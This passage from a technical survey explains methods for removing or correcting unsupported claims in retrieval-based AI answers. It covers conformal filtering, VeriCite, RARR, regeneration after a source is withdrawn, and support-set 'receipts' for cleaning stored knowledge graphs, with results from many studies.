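Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being unsupported. The chance that the answer has no unsupported claims is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Deleting five claims at random raises that chance to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and deleting all ten raises it to 100%. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that deletion can make a repair system look "arbitrarily good" on this kind of measure.

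This effect probably explains some of deletion's lead in their experiment. A builder can test for it by deleting the same number of claims at random and seeing how much of the improvement remains. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both the number of newly supported claims and how much of the original answer's supported content survived.

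### Deleting claims to meet a target

In the Leiden experiment, the researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 in advance, and it didn't correspond to any particular error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, start from the error rate instead. The builder chooses a target, such as 90% of answers with no false claims, and the method works out how strict the filter has to be:

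1. People check every claim in n sample answers, called the calibration set.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that is high enough to remove all the false claims.
4. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
5. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below that threshold.

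With 50 sample answers and a target of 90%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46, so the program uses the 46th lowest threshold.

The method guarantees a probability of at least 90% that all the remaining claims in a new answer are true. The proof relies on the new answer also having a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question is of the same kind as the sample questions, that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the others. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th is therefore 46/51, or just over 90%.

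The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new question could just as well have been one of the samples. The method does not assume anything about the quality of the confidence scores. It would meet its target even with random scores, but it would have to delete far more.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. They had the model answer each question five more times and scored each claim by how many of those answers contained it. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. The method removed every claim from one biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the new answer contained only a statement that the model was unsure and a suggestion to try a search engine.

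The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so a system that meets its target overall could do much worse on one subject. It can also fail when the questions or the model change. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from a different model. The results could fall below the target, especially in mathematics, so a builder who changes the model should collect a new calibration set. The results also fell sharply when the researchers swapped some true claims for plausible false ones.

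### Empty answers count as correct

An answer with no claims left contains no false claims, so the guarantee counts it as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, show how much this can matter when a model runs its own searches before answering. They measured whether every remaining claim had support. On one set of real search questions, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering. With a target of 95%, only 17% of the answers kept any claims at all, and 89% of those were fully supported. The overall score combines the two groups:

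overall score = share empty + share not empty × share of those fully supported = 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 ≈ 0.98

The filter scores about 98%, but 83 of those percentage points come from empty answers. In the other tests, which used two models and three sets of questions, 21% to 60% of answers kept at least one claim at this target.

The small calibration set may be part of the reason. Rehman and Yeh used 30 answers at a time. Because 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, the program had to use the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single bad answer in the calibration set could make the filter very strict for every new answer.

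A lower target keeps many more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 4% to 31% of claims survived at a target of 95%, compared with 20% to 60% at 90%. Builders who use these filters should report how many answers they leave empty. Chen and colleagues also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

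A gentler option is to make a doubtful claim less specific, as *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes. "The repairs cost 12 million euros" could become "The repairs cost millions of euros", which is true whether the bill was 9 million or 12 million. The vaguer wording is safer than a wrong figure, but it's not much use to someone who wants to know the cost.

### VeriCite discards claims and then looks for more

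Qian, Fan and colleagues, who also developed the generate-then-refine method, later built a system that discards unsupported statements and then goes back to the sources for material to fill the gaps. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe three stages:

1. The model writes an answer with citations. A verifier checks each statement against all the passages it cites, taken together, and the program discards any statement that fails.
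2. The model looks at each retrieved passage separately. If the passage seems useful, the model answers the question from that passage alone. The verifier checks these new statements too, and the program attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

In the original bridge answer, the first stage would discard sentences 3, 4 and 5. The second stage could then produce "The repairs cost 9 million euros [3]". It probably wouldn't produce a correct comparison between the shops' losses and the repair bill, because no single source contains both figures.

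The researchers tested VeriCite with five open models on four sets of questions. These results are for Llama-3-8B, with the first figure for the ordinary method, in which the model cites as it writes, and the second for VeriCite. Correctness is the share of expected facts that the answer contains, and the citation score combines precision and recall.

| Questions | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
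| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 38.4% → 41.6% | 69.5% → 77.7% |
| ELI5 (questions that ask for explanations) | 12.8% → 10.6% | 38.3% → 59.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 43.6% → 42.4% | 35.8% → 45.7% |
| MuSiQue (harder questions of the same kind) | 12.2% → 8.4% | 17.3% → 21.3% |

Citations improved on every set, but correctness improved only on the first. On ELI5, all five models' answers were less correct with VeriCite than with the ordinary method. A good explanation often connects facts from several places, and a statement that does this is harder to support from the passages it cites.

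Qian and colleagues also tested the system on ASQA with individual parts removed. Without the verifier, the citation score fell from 77.7% to 68.9%, but correctness hardly changed. Discarding unsupported statements therefore removed almost no correct facts from the answers to those questions. Without the second stage, correctness fell to 38.6%, about the same as with the ordinary method, so the gain in correctness depended on going back to the sources.

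VeriCite does not check the text after the third stage, where the model could introduce a mistake while combining the statements. Anyone who copies the design should run the verifier again on the final text.

### RARR and editing after writing

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system for finding evidence and editing an answer after a model has written it. It works on text from any model, with or without citations:

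1. A model writes questions that cover each point in the text.
2. The program searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage of up to four sentences.
3. A model decides whether the text and the passage give the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, a model edits the text to match the passage and changes as little else as possible.

In one example the researchers gave the model, a text says that airflow switches between a person's nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The source passage says about every two hours, so the edit changes only the time. Comparing answers to a question would probably also have prevented the restaurant mistake, because a sentence about the menu doesn't answer a question about the ambiance.

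RARR's evaluation measured both support and preservation. The preservation score is zero if the edit changes what the text was trying to say. Otherwise it is:

preservation = 1 − (characters changed / original length)

Changing "12" to "9" in the 34-character sentence "The repairs cost 12 million euros." takes two character edits, so preservation is about 94%.

RARR raised the share of supported sentences in answers to factual questions from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the edited texts kept their original intent. An older editing system called EFEC reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16%, because it often reduced the whole passage to one sentence or dropped the later ones. As in the Leiden experiment, the method that cut more text scored higher on support.

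More than half of the sentences still lacked support after RARR's edits. RARR changes a claim when it finds contradicting evidence but usually keeps the claim when it finds no evidence either way, so an invented detail that no web page mentions would probably stay.

Later systems changed different parts of this process. Chain-of-Verification has the model answer its checking questions separately, so that the first draft's wording influences the answers less. The Leiden program addresses RARR's tendency to keep unsupported claims by deleting a claim when it can't produce an acceptable edit. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes that asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside evidence can leave errors in place or add new ones.

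### When other claims depend on the edited one

RARR also corrected a false claim without correcting the conclusion that depended on it, a mistake that matters for any kind of repair. The original text said that Homer Simpson has five fingers, so he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found that he has four fingers and corrected the number, but the edited text still said he could count to five on one hand.

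Sentence 5 of the bridge answer has the same problem. It says local shops lost less than the repairs cost, and source 4 puts their losses at 10 million euros.

| Repair to sentence 4 | Effect on sentence 5 |
|---|---|
| Correct 12 million to 9 million | The sentence is false, because 10 million is more than 9 million |
| Delete the sentence | The comparison remains, but the answer no longer gives the repair cost |
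| Change the figure to "millions of euros" | The reader can't tell whether the comparison is true |

A program that only compares the sentences of the edited answer with each other would miss the error in the first row. The answer doesn't include how much the shops lost, so 9 million and "less than the repairs cost" don't visibly conflict. To catch the error, the program would also have to compare the answer with source 4.

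*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests how well models find sentences that need to change after an edit. It uses artificial research papers in which the researcher knows which sentences depend on which facts. In one paper, the number of documents in a dataset changes from 215 to 80. Any sentence that repeats the number has to change, and so does one that calls the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling".

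Models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". For sentences that only implied it, the five systems made between 14.8% and 70.5% of the necessary changes. Sentence 5 is one of these harder cases because it contains no figure to search for. Asking the best model to plan its edits first reduced its share of necessary changes made from 70.5% to 55.5%.

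Correcting a fact and having the model rewrite everything after it isn't reliable either. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this on 111 answers in which the model had made further claims after its first wrong fact. Correcting that fact and regenerating the rest reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement can't be credited to the correction.

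It may be better to work out the dependent claim again from the sources. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, built a question-answering system that collects documents step by step, discards all the conclusions it reached along the way, and then gives the model only the question and the source text for a final answer. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer, it scored 10.6 to 29.1 points higher than a system that checked and corrected its own steps. The two systems also chose documents differently, so discarding the earlier conclusions may not account for all of the gain. For sentence 5, a builder could give the model sources 3 and 4 and ask how the shops' losses compare with the repair cost, without showing it the old sentence.

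### A guarantee for dependent claims

A filter like Mohri and Hashimoto's deleted a slope from a mathematics answer but kept the step that used it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues extended the method to prevent this, using their graphs of which claims depend on which others. They call the remaining claims coherently factual if each one follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

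At each possible threshold, the program first deletes the claims that look too risky and then any claim that has lost something it depends on. It uses the claims that remain at each threshold to set the final one. With a target of 90%, the result is coherently factual with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee again holds only if the new question is of the same kind as the samples. It holds even if the graphs are inaccurate, but the program may then delete more than necessary.

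A builder could instead run Mohri and Hashimoto's filter unchanged, then delete any remaining claims that depend on the deleted ones. This would also give coherent answers if the graphs were good, but it tends to delete more than the target requires because the threshold is set without accounting for the second round of deletions.

On mathematics problems, the extended method made 90% of answers coherently factual and kept close to 80% of the claims. It didn't work for biographies because most facts in a biography don't follow from one another, and the language model that drew the graphs produced nonsense, including circular dependencies between claims. Many answers from retrieved sources are more like biographies than proofs, so for those it is probably enough to record dependencies for comparisons, totals and conclusions.

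The rule also covers deletion but not correction. If a program deletes sentence 4, the rule deletes sentence 5 as well. If the program corrects sentence 4 to 9 million, sentence 5 still has the claim it depends on, so the rule would keep it even though it is false. After any correction, a program should therefore do the following:

1. Find the claims that depend on the corrected one, using the removal log.
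2. Check each of them against the corrected claim and the sources together.
3. Rewrite or delete those that fail.
4. Repeat these steps for the claims that depend on anything it has just changed.

In the bridge answer, sentence 4 becomes "The repairs cost 9 million euros [3]". Sentence 5 fails the second step, but sources 3 and 4 together support the opposite claim, so it becomes "Local shops lost more than the repairs cost [3][4]". Because this edit reverses the original claim, a person should review it before it reaches the reader.

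## Generating the answer again without the source

A builder can regenerate the whole bridge answer, having the model write it again, instead of repairing single claims. This fixes dependent claims too, because the model writes a new comparison between the shops' losses and the repair cost. But it can also spoil sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

There are three ways to do it, and they leave different things in the model's context, the text the model receives before it writes.

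| Procedure | The source | The old answer | What the builder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model in the same conversation that a source is withdrawn | Still in the context | Still in the context | A notice of the withdrawal |
| Start afresh with the source removed | Gone | Gone | Nothing |
| Ask for a stricter answer from the same sources | Still in the context | Depends on the system | Stricter instructions |

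What the model learned in training remains in all three.

The first two make sense only when something is wrong with the source itself. In the bridge answer, removing source 3 would take away the correct repair cost, so the stricter answer is better there.

### Withdrawing a source in the same conversation

Suppose the publisher of source 2 retracts its traffic count, but source 5 also gives 40,000 vehicles a day. The claim in sentence 2 should stay and cite source 5 instead. A model told only that source 2 has been withdrawn might drop the claim.

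In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models a question, withdrew part of the evidence and asked the question again. The evidence and each model's first answer stayed in the conversation.

In the simplest task, the model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority, or the one with the highest score if none does. At first B has priority, so the answer is B. The next message withdraws the statement "B has priority".

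| | Scores | First answer | Correct answer after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay | A: 7, B: 9, C: 5 | B | B |
| The answer should change | A: 9, B: 7, C: 5 | B | A |

The models almost never got the first question wrong. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of the cases where it should stay the same.

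The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that rules out B and picks the best remaining answer will choose A both times. That is right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this, scoring 98.9% on the cases where the answer should change and 0.2% on the cases where it should stay.

Some models seem to confuse withdrawing a candidate's priority with withdrawing the candidate. Park and colleagues asked models for a brief reason before the answer. In one case, Gemma 3 12B chose a candidate for having "the highest score at 774", although the candidate who had lost priority scored 837. Writing a reason still raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% where the answer should stay the same, and lowered it only slightly where the answer should change.

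The other three tasks come from existing tests. In bAbI, the model uses reports of a person's movements to work out where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules.

| Task | First answer correct | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
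| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The models were often wrong before any fact was withdrawn, so some of their later errors on these tasks repeat earlier ones. But on FOLIO, in cases where the withdrawal should not change the answer, accuracy was less than half its initial level. The withdrawn fact in these cases can be irrelevant to the question. In one illustration, the question is whether Milo the cat is an animal, and the withdrawn fact is that Anna is a teacher.

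On FOLIO, whenever a withdrawal should change the answer, the correct new answer is "unknown". A model could get all of these cases right by answering "unknown" after every withdrawal, which may be why accuracy there was higher after the withdrawal than before it.

### Instructions and training

As a fix, Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, with wording such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported". When the answer should have stayed the same, these instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be accurate. Their effect ranged from a gain of 8.6 points on the candidate task to a loss of 0.8 points on FOLIO. The runs without instructions had separately generated first answers, so part of these small differences may be noise.

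Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better. Training on a task raised accuracy on that task by 31.5 to 53.2 points in cases where the answer should stay. But models trained on the candidate task gained only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks. A builder who fine-tunes should train and test on withdrawals from the system's own subject.

The ten models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models are thought to have, and they answered with a word or a letter instead of cited prose. Larger models did better on one task but not reliably on the others. Qwen3-32B was right in 97.8% of the candidate cases where the answer should stay, but in only 40.8% of the FOLIO cases and 28.2% of the ProofWriter ones.

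### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published this test on frontier models. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, on a related problem. For example, a user who has said they cycle to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The model has to notice that the old fact no longer applies. The best model succeeded 55.2% of the time. An explicit notice that a source has been withdrawn should be easier to act on, so models would probably do better when regenerating an answer without that source.

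*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) offers a closer comparison. In its main test, a user reveals a task bit by bit, and the model makes wrong guesses early. One method adds an analysis of the mistakes to the conversation. The other discards the model's messages and rebuilds the context from the user's requests and a record of any earlier work that an analyzing model judged correct.

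GPT-5.4 scored 77.0% with the added corrective analysis and 77.2% with the rebuilt context, up from 60.4% with neither. For GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, rebuilding was better on three of the four tasks, by up to 16 points, and worse on the fourth, though these were single runs. So a strong model may do as well with a detailed corrective analysis as with a rebuilt context, but the test concerned misread requests, and nobody has run it on withdrawn sources.

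### Keeping the old answer out of a fresh run

Generating the answer from scratch keeps a model from relying on what it wrote before. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations. A judge model found that 14.3% of 729 responses wrongly carried over something from an earlier answer. In 27 responses, it was a false fact.

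They then took the 96 responses with the three most common problems, replaced all the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and ran GPT-5.2 again. One new response included an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in the earlier replies. The judge found none of the problems in the new responses. Some would probably have gone away on any second run, but it is unlikely that all 96 would have.

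The process that prepares the new prompt can reintroduce the old answer. Many systems have a model summarize long conversations. In *Agentic Context Management*, a model was asked to write faithful summaries, and none of the 340 it wrote flagged an error by the assistant. Generating the answer again won't help if the new prompt includes a summary that repeats the 12 million figure.

Telling the preparing model, which extracts the user's request, to ignore the old answer isn't enough. When this model could also see the assistant's messages, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on code, and an instruction to use only what the user had said did not close the gap. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar finding that models grading text moved toward earlier scores they had been shown, even when told to disregard them. The builder should therefore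 withhold the old answer from the preparing model.

The same goes for the model's cache, the stored results of processing earlier text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In six of the models, blocking the answer's access to the first statement did not reduce the influence of "Thursday", because the models had already incorporated it when processing the text that followed. A fresh run should process the remaining text from the beginning, without reusing anything computed after the withdrawn source.

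Removing too much of the conversation can make an agent fail at its task. In a test where an agent fixes a customer's phone service, discarding all the assistant's messages lowered GPT-5.4's score from 68.4% to 0%. Those messages contained the results of its diagnostic checks, so it kept repeating the checks until it ran out of steps. A research system should store its search results separately from the conversation so that it can remove one source and keep the rest.

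### What a fresh answer can still get wrong

After a source is removed, a model can still answer from what it learned in training. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes a test in which a false passage named Nintendo as the developer of Microsoft SQL Server. With the passage and added text designed to make it persuasive, the model Gemma answered "Nintendo". With the passage deleted, it answered "Microsoft". That answer was correct, but if the 12 million came from training, a fresh run can easily produce it again. Another retrieved page may also have copied the claim from the withdrawn source. As with the source-removal test, getting the same claim again doesn't establish where it came from.

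The model may also give the old claim a new citation. If "The repairs cost 12 million euros [3]" becomes "The repairs cost 12 million euros [2]", a search for answers that cite source 3 will miss it, even though the claim is no more reliable than before.

Generating the answer again can also introduce errors that the old one didn't have. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents to revise long reports. When the feedback named one thing that a report lacked, the agents usually added it, but on average they damaged or lost 31% of the points the report had already covered. Among the four agents that cite sources, the share of cited claims with support fell on every set of questions, by 4.0 to 26.7 percentage points.

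LangChain's agent had the highest rate of damage under this kind of feedback, at 38.6%. According to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), it rewrites the report from scratch every time. Chen and colleagues also tried passing the revision to a separate model better at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the rate of damage from 29.6% to 10.7%, but citation support fell by 30.4 points instead of 22.2. These agents ran on models that are now old, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, so agents on newer models may well do better.

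Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. Suppose one of an answer's 13 claims fails its check, and the whole answer is generated again, with each new claim having an independent 4% chance of being wrong. The chance that the new versions of the 12 good claims are all correct is 0.96¹², or about 61%. Editing only the failed claim would have left the other 12 unchanged.

Every regenerated answer therefore needs the full check again:

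1. Split the new answer into claims and match its citation markers to them. The old list of claims no longer fits.
2. Check every citation, including those on sentences that look the same as before.
3. Compare the new claims with the removal log, and flag any stripped claim that has returned, with or without a citation.
4. Compare the new answer with the claims that passed before, to see what it has lost.

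Sources should keep their original identifiers. If a program removes source 3 and renumbers the rest, [4] in the new answer refers to the old source 5, and the two logs can't be compared. The builder should also limit the number of attempts, as with searches for a new source.

### Asking for a stricter answer from the same sources

If the sources are sound and the model misreported them, the model can try again with everything still in its context. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) supports keeping the source text. Given only a vague hint that something was wrong, models that still had the source corrected their result nearly always in arithmetic and 76% to 82% of the time in logic. When models without the source were asked "are you sure?", they only repeated the wrong value or declined to answer.

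Telling a model to use only the supplied context may have little effect. *Shaping the Document* tested various instructions for Mistral 7B to answer from a passage that falsely placed Paris in Asia, but in 16 of 20 runs the model still gave the answer it had learned in training. The passage was absurd, so this is a harsh test, but "only use the context" was among the instructions that failed.

A vague request can make the citations worse. When Chen and colleagues told Perplexity's research agent only to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new reports had no citations. A builder who tried to fix some bad citations this way would probably have lost all the citations in the report.

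Vaquill, the legal research company, asks the model for a stricter answer only when every citation in the original is out of range. Vaquill reasons that a single stray marker may be a slip, but an answer whose citations all point to missing sources was probably written from memory. The new prompt gives the number of real sources and tells the model to cite only those and to say so when it can't support a claim. The model gets one attempt, and the new answer goes through the same filter as the old one.

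The company used to regenerate answers routinely, but dropped that step because it "fired on nearly every complex query" and made users wait for little gain. The company gives no figures, but the decision is plausible because most long answers contain some citation that a check will flag.

The rule is narrow, as Vaquill intends. The bridge answer would not trigger it, because only [7] is out of range. An answer with nine invented markers and one that happens to be in range would not trigger it either. A builder could instead set a threshold, such as half the citations, but nobody seems to have published a test of where to set it.

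The new prompt also has a weakness. A model told there are five sources can put numbers from 1 to 5 on the same unsupported claims, and they would all pass because the filter checks only the numbers. Vaquill's separate verifier might catch them afterwards, but in a system without one, a second answer that passes the filter isn't evidence that the model has now read its sources.

### Regeneration and editing on the same answers

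No 2026 study seems to have removed a source and then compared a regenerated answer with an edited one. The Leiden experiment compared three kinds of editing but didn't include regeneration. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) comes closest, comparing small edits with whole-answer rewrites. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about long records of past conversations, but all the evidence stayed available.

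A simple rule picked out the answers most likely to need changes, such as refusals, lists and anything over 20 words. In one version, the model then replaced a few exact phrases, and in the other it rewrote the whole answer. Both versions started from the same 886 answers.

| | Small edits | Whole-answer rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the right answer | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| Score from a judge model | 88.1 | 88.3 |

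These are averages over all 1,986 questions, including those the rule left alone. The small edits had a slight but statistically significant lead in word overlap, while the difference in the judge's score could be due to chance.

Choosing which answers to revise mattered more than how they were revised. In a second test, on 451 questions about records of computer tasks, the model started with 183 correct answers. Revising every answer freely corrected 3 wrong answers but made 34 correct ones wrong. When a rule limited revision to 57 answers, small edits brought the total to 186 correct, and whole-answer rewrites brought it to 184. Most of the harm therefore came from rewriting answers that should have been left alone, which fits Vaquill's experience with routine regeneration.

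Small edits changed too little on another set of 200 questions, where many of the first answers lacked information. The judge scored three rounds of free revision at 51.5 and small edits at 46.8. Small edits can correct a phrase, but an answer missing half its content may need to be rewritten.

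## Correcting stored material built on a withdrawn source

Many systems store material for later use, such as finished answers, summaries of document collections and the notes an AI agent saves between tasks (its memory). When someone withdraws a source, the material built on it stays in the store, and later answers can draw on that material without retrieving the source. Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* that even in memory designed to link facts about a user, a claim may stay active after the conversation behind it is gone.

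### Records that were true when written

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software publishing. An assistant checks a code library. The library passes because the AI model it uses passed, and that model passed because its signing key was valid. The assistant stores only that the library passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, asks the assistant to publish the library. The request names only the library, which the revocation notice didn't mention, so a memory search finds the old pass and nothing about the key. The assistant publishes the library even though it would now fail the check.

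In long simulated conversations, an agent with this kind of memory published 62% of the objects that should have failed because of a dependency. Wang, Wu and colleagues then built Tether, which adds a field to each stored result listing the exact versions it depends on. Before every request, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program marks the result as unsettled to signal that the agent should check it again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects that should have failed and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

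Correcting a source fact isn't enough if the conclusions drawn from it stay in memory. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected false facts in an agent's memory but left the conclusions it had drawn from them. The agent then answered 90.7% of 462 test questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the outdated conclusions.

### Support sets

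AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each conclusion. When a conclusion has no valid reason left, the program withdraws it, then checks the conclusions that depended on it in the same way.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that traces every conclusion back to its starting assumptions. The system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are each enough to derive it. The conclusion stays as long as every assumption in at least one set still holds.

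For stored answers, the assumptions are statements in sources. Suppose sources 2 and 5 in the bridge example give independent traffic counts, both 40,000 vehicles a day, and source 1 gives a design limit of 50,000. The conclusion in a stored answer is that traffic is within the limit.

| Claim | Support sets |
|---|---|
| The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day | {2} or {5} |
| The design limit is 50,000 | {1} |
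| Traffic is within the limit | {1, 2} or {1, 5} |

To get the last label, the program merges each set from one of the two claims above it with each set from the other. Sources 1, 2 and 5 together would also be enough, but de Kleer's method leaves out any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.

| Source withdrawn | Traffic figure | Conclusion about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays, because of {5} | Stays, because of {1, 5} |
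| 1 | Stays | Goes |
| 2 and 5 | Goes | Goes |

A program couldn't get these results from a plain list of the three sources. If it deleted the conclusion whenever any listed source was withdrawn, it would delete it when source 2 was withdrawn, even though source 5 gives the same count. If it kept the conclusion as long as any listed source remained, it would keep it after source 1 was withdrawn, even though there would be no limit to compare the traffic with.

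The two counts must be independent. If source 5 copied its figure from source 2, {5} isn't a separate reason and should not be in the label.

In the older systems, a problem-solving program reported each inference as it made it. A language model doesn't produce such a record by default, so the builder has to ask for one and then check whether it is accurate.

### Three hundred cancer abstracts

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested this on 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that had really been retracted. Claude Sonnet and some ordinary software turned the abstracts into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It had four layers:

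| Layer | Items | How the system makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims | 2,784 | The model reads them from the abstracts |
| Merges | 165 | The model decides that two names mean the same thing |
| Inferred relations | 21,373 | A program applies published rules to the claims and merges |
| Summaries | 59 | The model describes a group of related things |

Choudhary then ran 300 search queries and counted a query as contaminated if its top ten results included an item that should have been removed along with the retracted papers.

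Existing systems typically delete only the extracted claims that have no source left. In one test, this reduced the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2% to 28.0%, because most of the damage was in the relations and summaries built on those claims. A second test withdrew every instance of a relation type that had been judged unsound, and the usual cleanup left the share unchanged at 36.8%.

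### Why comparing two builds doesn't help

Rebuilding the whole graph without the retracted papers and comparing it with the old one can't show which differences the retraction caused, because the model's output varies between builds. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, and no summary was the same in both. Removing the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items.

The figure of 6,248 is presumably so much lower because the build without the retracted papers reused saved model responses for the remaining abstracts. Saving every response may therefore give builders a more useful comparison, and Choudhary accepts that a system that stores its own decisions would vary less.

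Choudhary also says that rebuilding "is no repair" for a model that varies like this. That is too strong if the builder only wants a graph made without the retracted papers, since a rebuild produces one. But rebuilding takes as much work as the first build and replaces a lot of sound material with different material.

### Receipts and the audit

Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, has the model write support sets, the "receipts" of the paper's title, for each item in the same call that creates it. When a source is withdrawn, a program keeps each item that still has at least one unaffected support set. This step takes at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and needs no model. Choudhary estimates that writing the receipts for this graph cost about 30 cents.

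The receipts are the model's own account of its reasons, so Choudhary audited them:

1. Remove the withdrawn evidence.
2. Show the model what is left, along with its earlier conclusion, and ask whether it would still reach that conclusion.
3. Repeat the question until there are five independent replies.
4. Count the item as alive if at least four replies say yes, dead if at most one does, and undecided otherwise.

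The next table gives the share of receipts that agreed with the audit, leaving out undecided items.

| | After the 61 retractions | After withdrawing a type of relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68.4% of 19 | 84.6% of 26 |
| Summaries, one receipt each | 33.3% of 6 | 36.4% of 22 |
| Sentences in summaries, one receipt each | 100% of 61 | 87.6% of 121 |

Using a single receipt, or record of supporting evidence, for a whole summary gave the wrong result about two-thirds of the time. Every error kept a summary that the model would no longer write once the source was withdrawn. This happened mainly because the prompt asked for the evidence behind each sentence, but the system stored it all in one list and treated each entry as enough to support the entire summary.

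Suppose one sentence of a summary says that the bridge opened in 1932, from source 1, and another says that it carries 40,000 vehicles a day, from source 2. The stored receipt would be "{1} or {2}", which treats either source as enough, although the summary needs both. If source 2 were withdrawn, the program would keep both sentences because of source 1. With one receipt per sentence, it would delete only the second. In Choudhary's tests, removing only the sentences that had lost their support saved 33 of the 35 affected summaries.

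When asked for a receipt with every sentence, the model also wrote more and shorter sentences, with 857 averaging 7 words, compared with 181 averaging 16 before. A list of such short sentences is easy to maintain but may be tedious to read. A builder could store the list and have a model turn it into prose when someone needs it, but would then have to check the prose too.

The two-thirds figure comes from only 28 summaries. Ten further tests each withdrew a random tenth of the abstracts. Across those tests, 41% of 109 summary receipts were wrong, and the rate in a single test ranged from 21% to 70%. When Claude Opus built the graph instead, the share of receipts that wrongly kept a summary was 8% after the retractions and 50% after the relation was withdrawn. So a builder should run the audit on the model and prompts in use before trusting the receipts.

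### Deleting every affected summary

Choudhary also tested a simple policy of trusting the receipts for everything except summaries and deleting every summary that the withdrawal touched.

| What the program deletes | Contaminated queries, retractions | Contaminated queries, withdrawn relation |
|---|---|---|
| Only claims with no source left | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Everything whose receipt has no surviving set | 0.8% | 2.1% |
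| The same, plus every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using receipts. Deleting the summaries as well removed very little valid material, because 27 of the 28 summaries the audit could judge were already invalid.

An even cruder policy, deleting every item with any link to the withdrawn material, worked nearly as well. It left no contaminated queries and lowered recall, the share of relevant results found, by at most 1.6 percentage points. It needs only a list of sources for each item, which many systems already store. A builder with a similar collection could reasonably start with this policy and add support sets if it deletes too much.

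### What the model would still write

The audit tests whether the model would still reach a conclusion, not whether the remaining sources support it. As in the earlier source-removal test, the model may repeat what it learned in training, and the audit would then count the claim as surviving even though no remaining source supports it.

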